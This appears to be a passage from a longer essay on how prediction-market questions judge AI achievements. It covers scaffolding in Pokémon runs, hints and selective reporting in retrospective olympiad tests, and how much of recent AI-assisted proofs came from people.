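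In the comments on the Manifold question *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, a trader called GG complained about Claude's scaffolding on the grounds that remembering where you have been is part of playing Pokémon. GG had needed to keep track of the game from memory, while Claude had the information constantly printed and updated for it. GG thought that if other companies joined in, the race could turn into a contest to write the best scaffolding.

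On this view, scaffolding made for one task counts as human work. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, takes much the same position. Its official ranking is meant to measure the intelligence of the AI system rather than that of the people who prepared it, so the ranking excludes software built with knowledge of particular games or containing strategies for this type of game. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) objects less to such preparation. It says that an open task tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a heavily scaffolded one tests whether the agent can carry out and adapt a method supplied to it.

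Sketchy held a position between these two, accepting game-specific software as long as the model made the decisions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests a similar idea by giving models the same data-processing job at three levels of scaffolding. At the first, the software carries out every critical step and the model only fills in templates. At the second, the software handles the mechanical work, and the model decides whether to retry or skip when something fails. At the third, the model does everything, including submitting the results. The first level hid all the differences between models. This suggests a practical test, which is to compare a strong model with a weak one. If they get the same result, the software may be making the decisions.

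Scaffolding code can influence a model's decision without making it. For example, if a room has four exits and the scaffolding reports that the player can reach only one, the model still chooses where to go, but that choice no longer tests its understanding of the room.

### The program with a complete walkthrough

The question GG was commenting on allows prompting, scaffolding with tools, and setup before the run, but no other human assistance. A reply to GG gave an extreme example, in which the "AI" could read from memory the seed, a starting number that the game's chance events depend on. It could then look up that seed in a library containing the exact sequence of buttons that wins the game for each of 256 possible seeds.

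The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, has released a very similar "harness" that replays human moves and scores 100% on all the public games. The foundation published it to show why a high score on those games proves nothing.

If scaffolding counts as part of the system, the walkthrough program beats Pokémon without help. Few people would accept this as a win for an LLM, since the model has nothing to do. Anyone who counts scaffolding this way needs to add a condition, perhaps that the run would fail with a much weaker model.

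People who regard task-specific scaffolding as disguised human work can easily reject the library. But a strict version of their rule would also exclude Claude's stream, which was the model of an acceptable run in Sketchy's market. The stream used code that reads the player's position from Pokémon Red's memory, and that code has no other use.

Sketchy's approach excludes the library too, because the code picks every button. But if the developer gives the model the same walkthrough as text, the model reads "four steps up, then press A" and decides to do it. An LLM is then making all the decisions, and the criteria expressly allowed knowledge files. Nothing in the criteria clearly ruled this out before June 4, when Sketchy clarified that the scaffolding must not egregiously bypass the need for the LLM to drive itself. Zhang considered giving Gemini an outside walkthrough but decided against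 it for fairness. A walkthrough is a very long hint given before the run, so a rule about who makes the decisions needs a separate rule about what information the model can be given.

Some scaffolding already includes a partial walkthrough. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible. A team called Deepest gave its agent a "Guidebook" with advice such as choosing the creature Mudkip, which has an advantage over that leader. The team also supplied pictures of buildings the agent had to find. It called the agent fully autonomous, and the organizers gave the team a special award for finishing in the fewest steps, 649. That description is quite misleading if preparation counts as help, but otherwise fair, because the agent received no outside map data and no human feedback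 while playing.

A model may also have memorized a walkthrough in training. Guidance Gemini's suggestions, which Zhang's software labeled "Walkthrough", came from what Gemini had learned about the game and were often wrong. *The Brave Wanderer*, a blog post about Claude Fable 5 playing Pokémon FireRed, reports that the model wrote down the item name "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game showed it. No rule about scaffolding can prevent this. To avoid the problem, the blogger switched to a little-known fan-made game released in January 2026.

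### When any scaffolding is allowed

Jacob Pfau's Manifold question about out-forecasting the Metaculus community allowed unlimited scaffolding. This is much safer in forecasting than in Pokémon because nobody can write a walkthrough of events that haven't happened. Pfau also proposed requiring a prospective study, in which the system forecasts before the outcomes are known, that covers at least half the questions on Metaculus. The coverage requirement would stop a developer from picking a few favorable topics.

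Pfau's fallback rule also limits preparation to four months of engineering time, though only for the hypothetical system. The criteria don't mention the remaining loophole, which is that a program could copy the community's forecast and adjust it slightly. To win that way, the program would still have to adjust the forecast in the right direction.

### Measuring what scaffolding adds

Disputes like the one over Gemini's map would be easier to settle if someone ran the same model with and without the disputed part of the scaffolding. The streams were too slow and expensive for this, with each run taking weeks. The developers also counted "steps", "actions" and "turns" differently.

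Karten and colleagues tried to separate the model's contribution from the scaffolding's. They compared systems on five features: what information about the game the model gets, its tools, its memory, how it receives feedback on its own play, and whether anyone has trained it for the task. They then put five leading models into the same scaffolding and had them play Emerald up to the first gym leader, a stretch with 15 milestones. Unlike in the streams, the game kept running while the model was thinking.

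Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human took 1 hour 22 minutes. The models used the same scaffolding, so the differences between their times are informative.

The researchers also varied the scaffolding. Without it, the leading models completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations. When the researchers connected models to the game through general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, with tools for reading the game's state and finding paths, the agents lost track of where they were in the story. Only 6 of the 22 teams with valid entries in the accompanying competition reached the end. The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds. It used a language model to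 split the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks on the scripts. Because the language model did its work before the final run, the system is an odd fit for a question about whether "an LLM" can play.

These results show that the scaffolding was necessary, but they can't be used to split the credit between the model and the scaffolding. If each scores 0% alone and they score 100% together, it makes no sense to say that 60% of the result is due to the model.

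Tests outside Pokémon have also compared the same model in different scaffolding. The largest effects come from ARC-AGI-3, where the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the full public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from complete failure to an almost perfect score on one game but made no progress on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

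At that time, the official ARC-AGI-3 ranking used no game-specific harness, only a short prompt and an interface. Even this minimal setup could affect performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out the game again on each turn. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, as its own products do. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted such settings provided that they were not developed for the benchmark, were open to all customers, and appeared in the published results along with the cost.

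The foundation now publishes two scores, one using the same minimal harness for every model and one using the model provider's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar comparisons for software work, and *PolyWorkBench* (2026) does so for long multilingual workflows.

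| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one ARC-AGI-3 game (*ARC-AGI-3*) | 0.0% | 97.1% | Handcrafted harness added |
| Claude Opus 4.6, another ARC-AGI-3 game (*ARC-AGI-3*) | 0.0% | 0.0% | Same harness added |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games (OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% | Reasoning kept, old messages summarized |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, non-public ARC-AGI-3 games (ARC Prize) | 62.7% | 98.6% | Provider's memory features |
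| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro (*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*) | 45.9% | 55.4% | Standard scaffold replaced by Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 4.8, multilingual workflows (*PolyWorkBench*) | 69.8% | 92.3% | Codex replaced by Claude Code |

Scaffolding doesn't always matter this much. In *PolyWorkBench*, GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one percentage point between harnesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks in three harnesses each. Each model's best score in three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. But these were all general-purpose coding harnesses with similar abilities, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding a map of the Safari Zone.

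General software can also produce large gains. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in *Prime Agent*, compared with 30% in an official result. Their harness gives the model a lasting workspace for code and leaves the strategy to the model. They took the 30% from published scores because their own reruns of rival harnesses had scored lower. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the harness.

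Models have started to write scaffolding as well, which weakens the complaint that scaffolding is disguised human work. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, play five games through it, and revise the code twice. Scores across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Scores improved more on the five practice games than on games held back for testing, so a model, like a person, can tailor its software too closely to familiar games.

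Developers have since removed many of the parts of the Pokémon scaffolding that traders argued about. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that by around March 2026 Gemini had won Pokémon Blue without the minimap, the ready-made pathfinding and boulder helpers, or the calculated list of passable tiles, although it could write its own programs to find paths. *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* quotes Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, which describes a win in FireRed from screenshots alone. If Sketchy had insisted on scaffolding no more helpful than Claude's, the market would probably have resolved NO at the end of 2025, a few months before Gemini won with roughly that level of help.

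## Tests run after the solutions are public

A developer can give a model a walkthrough of Pokémon because people worked out how to win the game decades ago. Olympiad problems, by contrast, are supposed to be new, and the committee that selects them tries to reject any that resemble known ones. That protection ends soon after the contest, when people post solutions online. In a *retrospective test*, an AI system attempts problems whose solutions are already public.

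A system tested after the solutions are public can get help even if nobody intervenes during the run. The solutions may be in its training data, which researchers call contamination. The person writing the prompts may have read the solutions and may unintentionally steer the model toward the right approach. Researchers may also try many set-ups and report only the one that worked, much as the team leader in Tao's example submits only the best solution. In each case, the log of the successful run could contain no sign of the help.

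### A gold medal for a public model

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported that a publicly available model could solve five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper's first version came out on July 21, a day after the Olympiad ended, and covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released in June. Five complete solutions are worth 35 of the 42 points, the score Google and OpenAI had announced for their unreleased systems.

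Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, which Huang and Yang considered too few for a typical olympiad problem, so they spread the work over many requests. The model wrote a solution, then reviewed and improved it with a fresh token budget. The same model, given a different prompt, then acted as a verifier and wrote a "bug report" listing critical errors, which break the proof, and justification gaps, where the argument is incomplete. An optional step removed mistaken complaints from the report. The model then revised its solution and the verifier checked it again. The pipeline accepted a solution only if it passed the verifier five times, and rejected it if serious faults kept coming back. Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure until they had a solution or gave up. The model worked without web search, code or other tools.

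In the first two versions of the paper, Gemini got hints for two problems. The hint for Problem 1 was to use mathematical induction, which proves a statement for a starting case and then shows that each case follows from the one before. The hint for Problem 2 was to use analytic geometry, which describes figures with coordinates and equations.

Problem 1 shows how much such a hint gives away. In it, *n* different lines cover a triangular grid with *n* points on each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and the problem asks how many of the lines can be sunny. The edge of the triangle contains 3*n* − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the lines would cover at most 2*n* edge points, which is too few when *n* is greater than 3. So one line must run along a side. Removing it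 leaves a smaller triangle with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces the problem to *n* = 3, where checking the cases gives 0, 1 or 3. Adding sides back shows that these numbers work for every larger *n*.

A solver given the hint "use induction" knows to look for a way to shrink the triangle, but still has to think of counting the points on its edge. Huang and Yang argued that their hints contained no insight specific to the problem and only reduced the amount of searching. But they chose one technique as the hint for Problem 1 and a different one for Problem 2. Their defense would be good if they had tried a list of standard techniques on every problem and used the verifier to pick the successful attempts. Choosing the right technique in advance from a list of ten could save up to nine-tenths of the work.

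General advice doesn't have this flaw, because someone can write it without knowing what the problems will be. Google acknowledged in its announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that its official system's instructions also included "general hints and tips" on olympiad problems.

### What the later versions changed

In the third version of the paper, Huang and Yang removed the two hints, changed nothing else in the code, and still got solutions to both problems. They describe the amount of computation only as "higher". The fourth version, dated October 1, 2025, added xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Gemini and the two new models all solved the same five problems without hints and failed on Problem 6. Huang and Yang changed the paper's title, which had named only Gemini, and moved the solutions that used hints to an appendix.

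These versions address the complaint about hints fairly well. The published prompts instruct the model to be rigorous and explain how to grade a proof, but contain nothing about the 2025 problems. Huang and Yang had also used the verifier since well before the olympiad. Contamination isn't a concern for Gemini or Grok-4, which came out before the contest. GPT-5 came out afterward, and Huang and Yang argued that any contamination would raise its score with or without the pipeline. But contamination might raise the score more with the pipeline, if the pipeline gives a model repeated chances to reconstruct a proof it has partly memorized.

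Selective reporting is harder to rule out. *IMO 2025 Problem Solver*, the instructions published with Yang and Huang's (2025) code, recommends running 10 to 20 agents in parallel on harder problems. The log folders contain "example successful run logs", so a reader can't use them to work out how often the pipeline failed. The instructions also include a sample command that runs 15 agents on Problem 1 with the extra prompts "focus_on_geometry" and "use_induction".

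### Two markets and a promised refund

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required credible evidence that people outside the company that trained a model had used it to produce gold-medal solutions. Its creator, Lovre, resolved it NO on July 29, citing *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions. No model in that evaluation reached 40% on the olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, even though it generated 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best one for grading.

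A trader named placebo_username asked why Huang and Yang's result didn't count, and suggested leaving time for people to try clever prompts with older models. Lovre replied that Huang and Yang had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. Lovre compared this to *p-hacking*, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives the result they want, and joked that pasting in the solutions and asking the model to repeat them was sure to solve all six problems.

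Lovre was right to object to the hints. The criteria didn't mention them, but Lovre had explained months earlier that the market was meant to minimize the information the model received from the olympiad. The objection to the 20 samples is weaker. If the verifier chooses among them without seeing the official solution, they affect only how much compute the model uses.

Lovre also acted quickly. According to its description, the market would follow a larger Manifold market where possible, and Lovre would seek a consensus among traders in complicated cases. The larger market didn't resolve until December.

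The Manifold market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, run by RichBran, allowed a model to "demonstrate equivalent performance" after the problems came out, as long as someone claimed the result by September 1. One trader asked how much scaffolding was allowed. Another, LeonLinuxlu, who admitted to not being "a disinterested party", cited the hints and the lack of a stated time limit, and argued that scaffolding should disqualify the result unless someone had announced it before the olympiad. A third, Bayesian, also leaned against counting it. RichBran's criteria required only the model to be older than the contest, which left open whether newer scaffolding was allowed. On September 13, eleven days after trading closed, the market stood at 5% and was still unresolved.

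Lovre offered to admit the error and pay every YES bettor twice what they would have won, on two conditions. Someone had to find a prompting strategy that made one of the existing models win gold on the 2025 problems, and exactly the same strategy then had to get that model gold or close to it in 2026. Lovre considered this "extraordinarily unlikely".

Nobody appears to have published that test. Existing customers could still use Gemini 2.5 Pro when the 2026 problems came out in July, but new customers could not, according to a complaint on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*. The directory page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that Google then set the model's shutdown for December 1.

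Newer models did very well at the maths Olympiad in 2026, and RedNote's model achieved the first perfect score by an AI (Chen, 2026). These results aren't relevant to Lovre's promise, which concerned the older models.

Tests run after the solutions are public can also involve selection. For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, which makes a coding agent, tested eight models on the 2026 problems. After the first runs revealed faults in how the agent handled tool calls, Cline fixed them, made several attempts with every model, and reported the best score on each problem. The fixes gave the models no mathematical help. Taking the best scores matters more, because DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30 points and the cut-off for gold was 29. It would have missed gold if its total from a single attempt at each problem had been two points lower.

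### Testing the pipeline on other problems

Huang and Yang released their code on July 24, 2025. Within weeks, MathArena ran it with Gemini on that year's International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), which was the closest thing to the test Lovre wanted. The competition took place after the release, so nobody could have adapted the published prompts to its problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from a team at Google, later reported expert grades for the same combination on a set of proof problems, some of them newly written.

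| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 31.6%, best of 32 | 85.7%, by Huang and Yang's count |
| IMC 2025 | 57.7% | 94.5% |
| USA olympiad 2025 (Google's set) | 33.3% | 52.4% |
| IMO 2024 (Google's set) | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| Newly written problems (Google's set) | 15.9% | 17.5% |

The IMC result would have ranked third among 434 human contestants, while Gemini alone would have ranked 92nd. This is good evidence that Lovre was too confident in saying that prompts written without knowledge of the solutions could not usually close such a large gap. But the IMC is an undergraduate contest that tests wider knowledge, and its problems may be easier for a model trained on many textbooks.

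The results on the newly written problems suggest the opposite, since the pipeline added less than two percentage points there. Without the pipeline, Gemini scored higher on these problems than on the 2024 olympiad, so they were not simply too hard for it. One possible explanation is that the pipeline works better on problems whose solutions are already online. The samples are small, though. If the 2024 set was scored out of the usual 42 points, the pipeline's gain there was only five points, less than one full solution is worth. Google also had an interest in the comparison, because its own gold-medal system scored highest on the new problems, at 61.1%.

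The pipeline probably made Gemini much better at writing proofs. It is still unclear whether it made the model good enough to win gold on an olympiad that neither the model nor the researchers had seen.

### Can a new model take an old olympiad?

Traders on the larger market that Lovre planned to follow, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had argued about retrospective tests before the 2025 contest. The market grew out of a bet between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In early 2025, a trader named AdamK suggested testing OpenAI's new o3-mini on the 2024 problems and having results within a week.

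Eric Neyman objected that only the 2025 olympiad could now count, because the description required an AI "made before the IMO". AdamK replied that the original discussion had covered several years' contests and set the end of 2025 as the deadline for the capability to exist. In AdamK's view, a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems would show that capability if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen them. AdamK added that Metaculus's question on the 2025 informatics olympiad permitted such a test.

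Neyman answered with a hypothetical case in which o3 won gold on the 2024 problems, but no model built before the 2025 olympiad won gold in 2025. Neyman saw no reading of the question under which this would resolve YES. Another trader added that an AI trained after a contest could have the questions and answers in its training data, and that the only way to rule this out was to use one trained before the problems were public.

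Christiano said he would judge only the 2025 olympiad. His criterion was "an AI system built before the IMO", and he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

AdamK's argument about ability was reasonable, because a model that has never seen a problem faces the same task whether the problem is a day or a year old. But outsiders can check a model's release date much more easily than whether it has been exposed to the problem. Christiano's rule excludes some valid evidence to make checking simpler.

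Christiano's rule still does not define "system." The first version of Huang and Yang's result used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which existed before the 2025 contest, with hints for Problems 1 and 2 that were written afterward. This result would meet the rule if "system" means only the model, but not if it includes the prompts.

A trader also asked why the market stayed open until December if the AI had to exist by July. Another answered that a company might build a winning system in time and announce it months later. The second trader also guessed that Christiano might concede if the build date was unclear but the training data clearly predated the contest.

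### What each safeguard can exclude

| Safeguard | Solutions in the training data | Prompts shaped by the solutions | Unreported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model frozen before the contest | Excluded | Possible | Possible |
| Model, prompts and scaffolding all frozen | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |
| Training cut-off before the contest | Excluded if the date is accurate | Possible | Possible |
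| Fresh problems, attempted before solutions appear | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |
| Short reporting window | Less likely | Possible | Fewer, but possible |

Freezing the model, prompts and scaffolding before the solutions are public gives the most protection, provided that the system also has no web access during the test. A public, dated copy of the code, like the one MathArena used for the IMC, lets outsiders check the prompts and scaffolding. A model hosted by a company is harder to freeze because the company can withdraw it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with publicly downloadable weights don't have this problem.

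A training cut-off, the date after which a model's developer added no new data, would allow the kind of test AdamK wanted. But outsiders usually have to trust the developer about the date, and later rounds of training may use newer material. They can test for contamination by showing a model part of a problem and checking whether it can supply the rest, but *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) discusses both false alarms and missed cases in such tests.

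Even an accurate date doesn't rule out that similar problems were online earlier. Huang and Yang cite a finding that 8 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, an American math contest, had close analogs online beforehand.

Using new problems helps only if they are new to the people running the test as well as to the model. Gemini had never seen the 2025 olympiad problems, but by the time Huang and Yang published their result, anyone could look up an approach that worked.

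A short reporting window gives researchers less time to train on the solutions or try new set-ups. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* allowed one month after the 2025 contest. But a short window doesn't prevent hints, since typing "use induction" takes only seconds. Huang and Yang's first version would have met that deadline with weeks to spare. Their fourth version, with solutions from three models and no hints, came out a month after RichBran's deadline. In this case, a short window would have admitted the first version but not the fourth, which is stronger evidence.

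Public solutions make grading easier, as long as the system solving the problems has no access to them. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that attempted the 2026 olympiad. Its developers gave several published solutions to a separate AI judge, which scored the finished proofs against the official marking scheme. They then had a former olympiad medallist mark the same proofs independently.

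## When people supplied some of the ideas: questions about AI solving open problems

People can give an AI system some of the ideas for solving an open problem, even though nobody has a solution to copy into the prompt. They can guide the system while it works, or they may have published part of the method years earlier. A question about whether AI will solve such a problem therefore needs an *authorship clause* in its resolution criteria to specify how much of the mathematics must come from the AI.

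### Three authorship clauses

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2003. The Manifold question *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, by the user yaqubali, covers the other six. People may design, train, fine-tune or prompt the model, but the AI must produce the complete argument autonomously, and nobody may add "new mathematical insights". A peer-reviewed paper or a submission accepted by the Clay institute must also show that an AI generated the proof. Traders put the chance at 84% in October 2025.

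The clause contradicts itself about prompting. It allows people to prompt the model, but then limits their help to setting up the architecture, curating publicly available training data and checking the formatting. A trader asked whether a human who solved one of the problems with significant help from AI would count, and had received no answer as of October 2025.

The Manifold user AJama instead gave the question *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* separate answers for a human proof made without significant AI assistance, a proof that an AI "(mostly) independently generates", and a proof with substantial contributions from both. In February 2026, traders gave these 1.7%, 3% and 20%, with 75% on no proof. Joint work has its own answer, but "mostly" and "substantial" overlap, so if an AI does 80% of the work and a mathematician does the rest, both the AI answer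 and the joint answer fit.

Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, had a 2026 question about unsolved problems collected by the research group Epoch AI. The degree of AI involvement doesn't matter under the question's criteria, so the resolver doesn't have to work out who thought of what. But under a clause like this, a mathematician's solution that took one minor step from a chatbot could count the same as a solution an AI system produced alone.

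### What OpenAI's agents were given

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth the motion out. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can still develop a *singularity*, where speeds grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that a flow can break down under a smooth external force.

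On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's staff heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had recently begun training a much stronger model and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). For the Navier–Stokes problem, they gave some groups of agents statements A and B, which say that smooth solutions always exist, and gave other groups C and D, which say that they sometimes don't. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

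The staff also set easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and about 100 agents solved it in roughly 50 hours. The staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.

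A group of about 10,000 agents, guided in this way, proved version C on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, put the cost in the millions of dollars. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) used a single sentence to describe the agents both as autonomous and as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

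Both descriptions are fair. Nobody at OpenAI reports having written a step of the proof. But moving agents toward the most promising problem resembles what the team leader does in Tao's olympiad. Changing the model partway through would also have disqualified the run under Sokolowski's Pokémon rule.

### The human work behind the proof

The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026) depends on a choice of external force. A mathematician can make almost any flow satisfy the equations by adding the right force. The difficulty is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth.

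The proof uses a vortex that narrows as it spins faster. Each time the remaining time before the singularity falls by a factor of 100, the vortex core's radius shrinks by a factor of about 10 and its highest speeds grow by slightly more than that. The core's energy still falls toward zero because its volume shrinks so fast. In a ring around the core, this flow alone would need an infinite force, so the proof adds small pulses that move momentum within the fluid and cancel the infinite part of that force.

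Researchers had already worked on building a singularity with a carefully chosen force. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The society refers to their papers as numbers 6 to 8 in OpenAI's reference list. One version of OpenAI's paper has 16 references, none by these three, so OpenAI probably added their papers in a revision.

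Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were doing similar work. They had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work with help from Claude and OpenAI's models. On September 7 they released proofs that several fluid equations, including Euler's, can break down under a smooth force. Forkast reported that Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their approach to Navier–Stokes.

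### Buckmaster's complaint

Buckmaster said that OpenAI at first told the pair that its model had received only the problem statement, with very little human input. By his account, he learned on a September 6 call that a whole team had been working on the problem, had given the model easier problems first, and had used Codex to write the prompt the team showed him. The account OpenAI published two days later included the team's choices, the easier problems and the use of Codex to guide the agents. A market that had resolved on the shorter description would have relied on a misleading account of the run, whichever version of the conversation is right.

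Buckmaster was also suspicious of the route, because few people were working on the version with a force and he didn't think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. This point is weaker than it seems, because versions C and D, which include a force, are part of the official problem, and OpenAI says it gave agents all four versions.

Whether the model drew on the pair's drafts is harder to settle. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting drafts into Codex throughout their project. According to Live Science, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions or given it access to them, and got no answer. OpenAI later said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products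 was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out.

OpenAI said that the proofs differ considerably, and that its Euler result has no external force while theirs does. Buckmaster disputes that the approaches are different. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. According to Forkast, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck called them "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

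The possible use of the drafts affects how a question about autonomy should resolve. If the model learned a key idea from them, that idea came from people, even if nobody at OpenAI knew the model had used them. Much of the quarrel was about credit and the timing of the announcements, which don't affect the resolution.

### Does Navier–Stokes count?

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the proof probably satisfies the main part of yaqubali's clause, because the staff chose problems, allocated agents and passed on insights that the agents had produced. Trying the Euler equations first was a mathematical choice, but removing viscosity is such an obvious simplification that few experts would call it a new insight.

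A stricter reader could still reject the proof because yaqubali's list of permitted help does not include follow-up prompts or the reallocation of agents. The list also allows people to curate only "publicly available" training data, and data from private Codex sessions is not public. Very few commercial models would meet that requirement, so yaqubali may not have intended it.

The prompts would be the best evidence of whether people supplied some of the ideas. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of them. A prompt like "try a contracting vortex" would contain a human insight, while "try something different from the other groups" would not.

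AJama's categories would also be open to dispute if they covered Navier–Stokes. OpenAI said its internal system produced the proof, but in the same announcement credited "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers". The European Mathematical Society called the result joint work by mathematicians and AI models. "AI model" seems the better answer if the category concerns who found the argument, but the result was a collaboration if building the system and managing the agents count as contributions. A question with a clause like Polymarket's would clearly resolve YES.

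### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved it "working with Claude" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

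The human role was quite different from the one in September. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and a large set of results OpenAI released in October. According to the report, most of those results came from a single prompt. A number theorist guiding a model for months has many chances to supply an idea or reject a bad one.

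This proof probably fails yaqubali's clause, because nobody has shown that the AI produced the argument autonomously, and months of expert guidance suggest it didn't. Under AJama's clause, the natural answer is "Human-AI Collaboration", which traders in February rated nearly seven times as likely as "AI Model".

| Clause | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| yaqubali: AI produces the whole argument, people add no new insight | Probably passes, but fails on a strict reading of the permitted help | Probably fails |
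| AJama: human, AI or joint | AI or joint | Joint |
| Polymarket: degree of AI involvement disregarded | Passes | Passes |

The table leaves out publication requirements. AJama's market requires a proof in a prestigious journal and resolves N/A if there is no verified proof by 2028. Editors could easily still be reviewing a proof nobody can yet read when that deadline passes, so the market might return everyone's bets even though the hypothesis has been proved.

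Press coverage wouldn't have helped a resolver much. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) credits the model, but the summary says that Alpöge had *used* Claude. Scientific American's headline said that an Anthropic mathematician had proved the hypothesis. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Lean organizations congratulated Alpöge on "Alpöge's proof". The mathematician Michael Rubinstein called his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A question that relied on credible reports that "AI" had solved the problem could resolve yes or no depending on which description the resolver followed.

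A readable proof would help readers identify the new ideas, but they would need the record of Alpöge's conversations with Claude to tell which of the two had those ideas first. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with help from three AI systems. The guide includes a census of the published results that the Lean code uses. By November 22 it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved statements.

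No question on Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket or Kalshi appears to have a published record of resolving on who found either proof. The known copies of yaqubali's and AJama's markets are from before the announcements, so they don't show how either creator ruled. Questions about the date alone don't require deciding who found the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as noting that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Those forecasts were badly wrong whether Alpöge or Claude deserves the credit.

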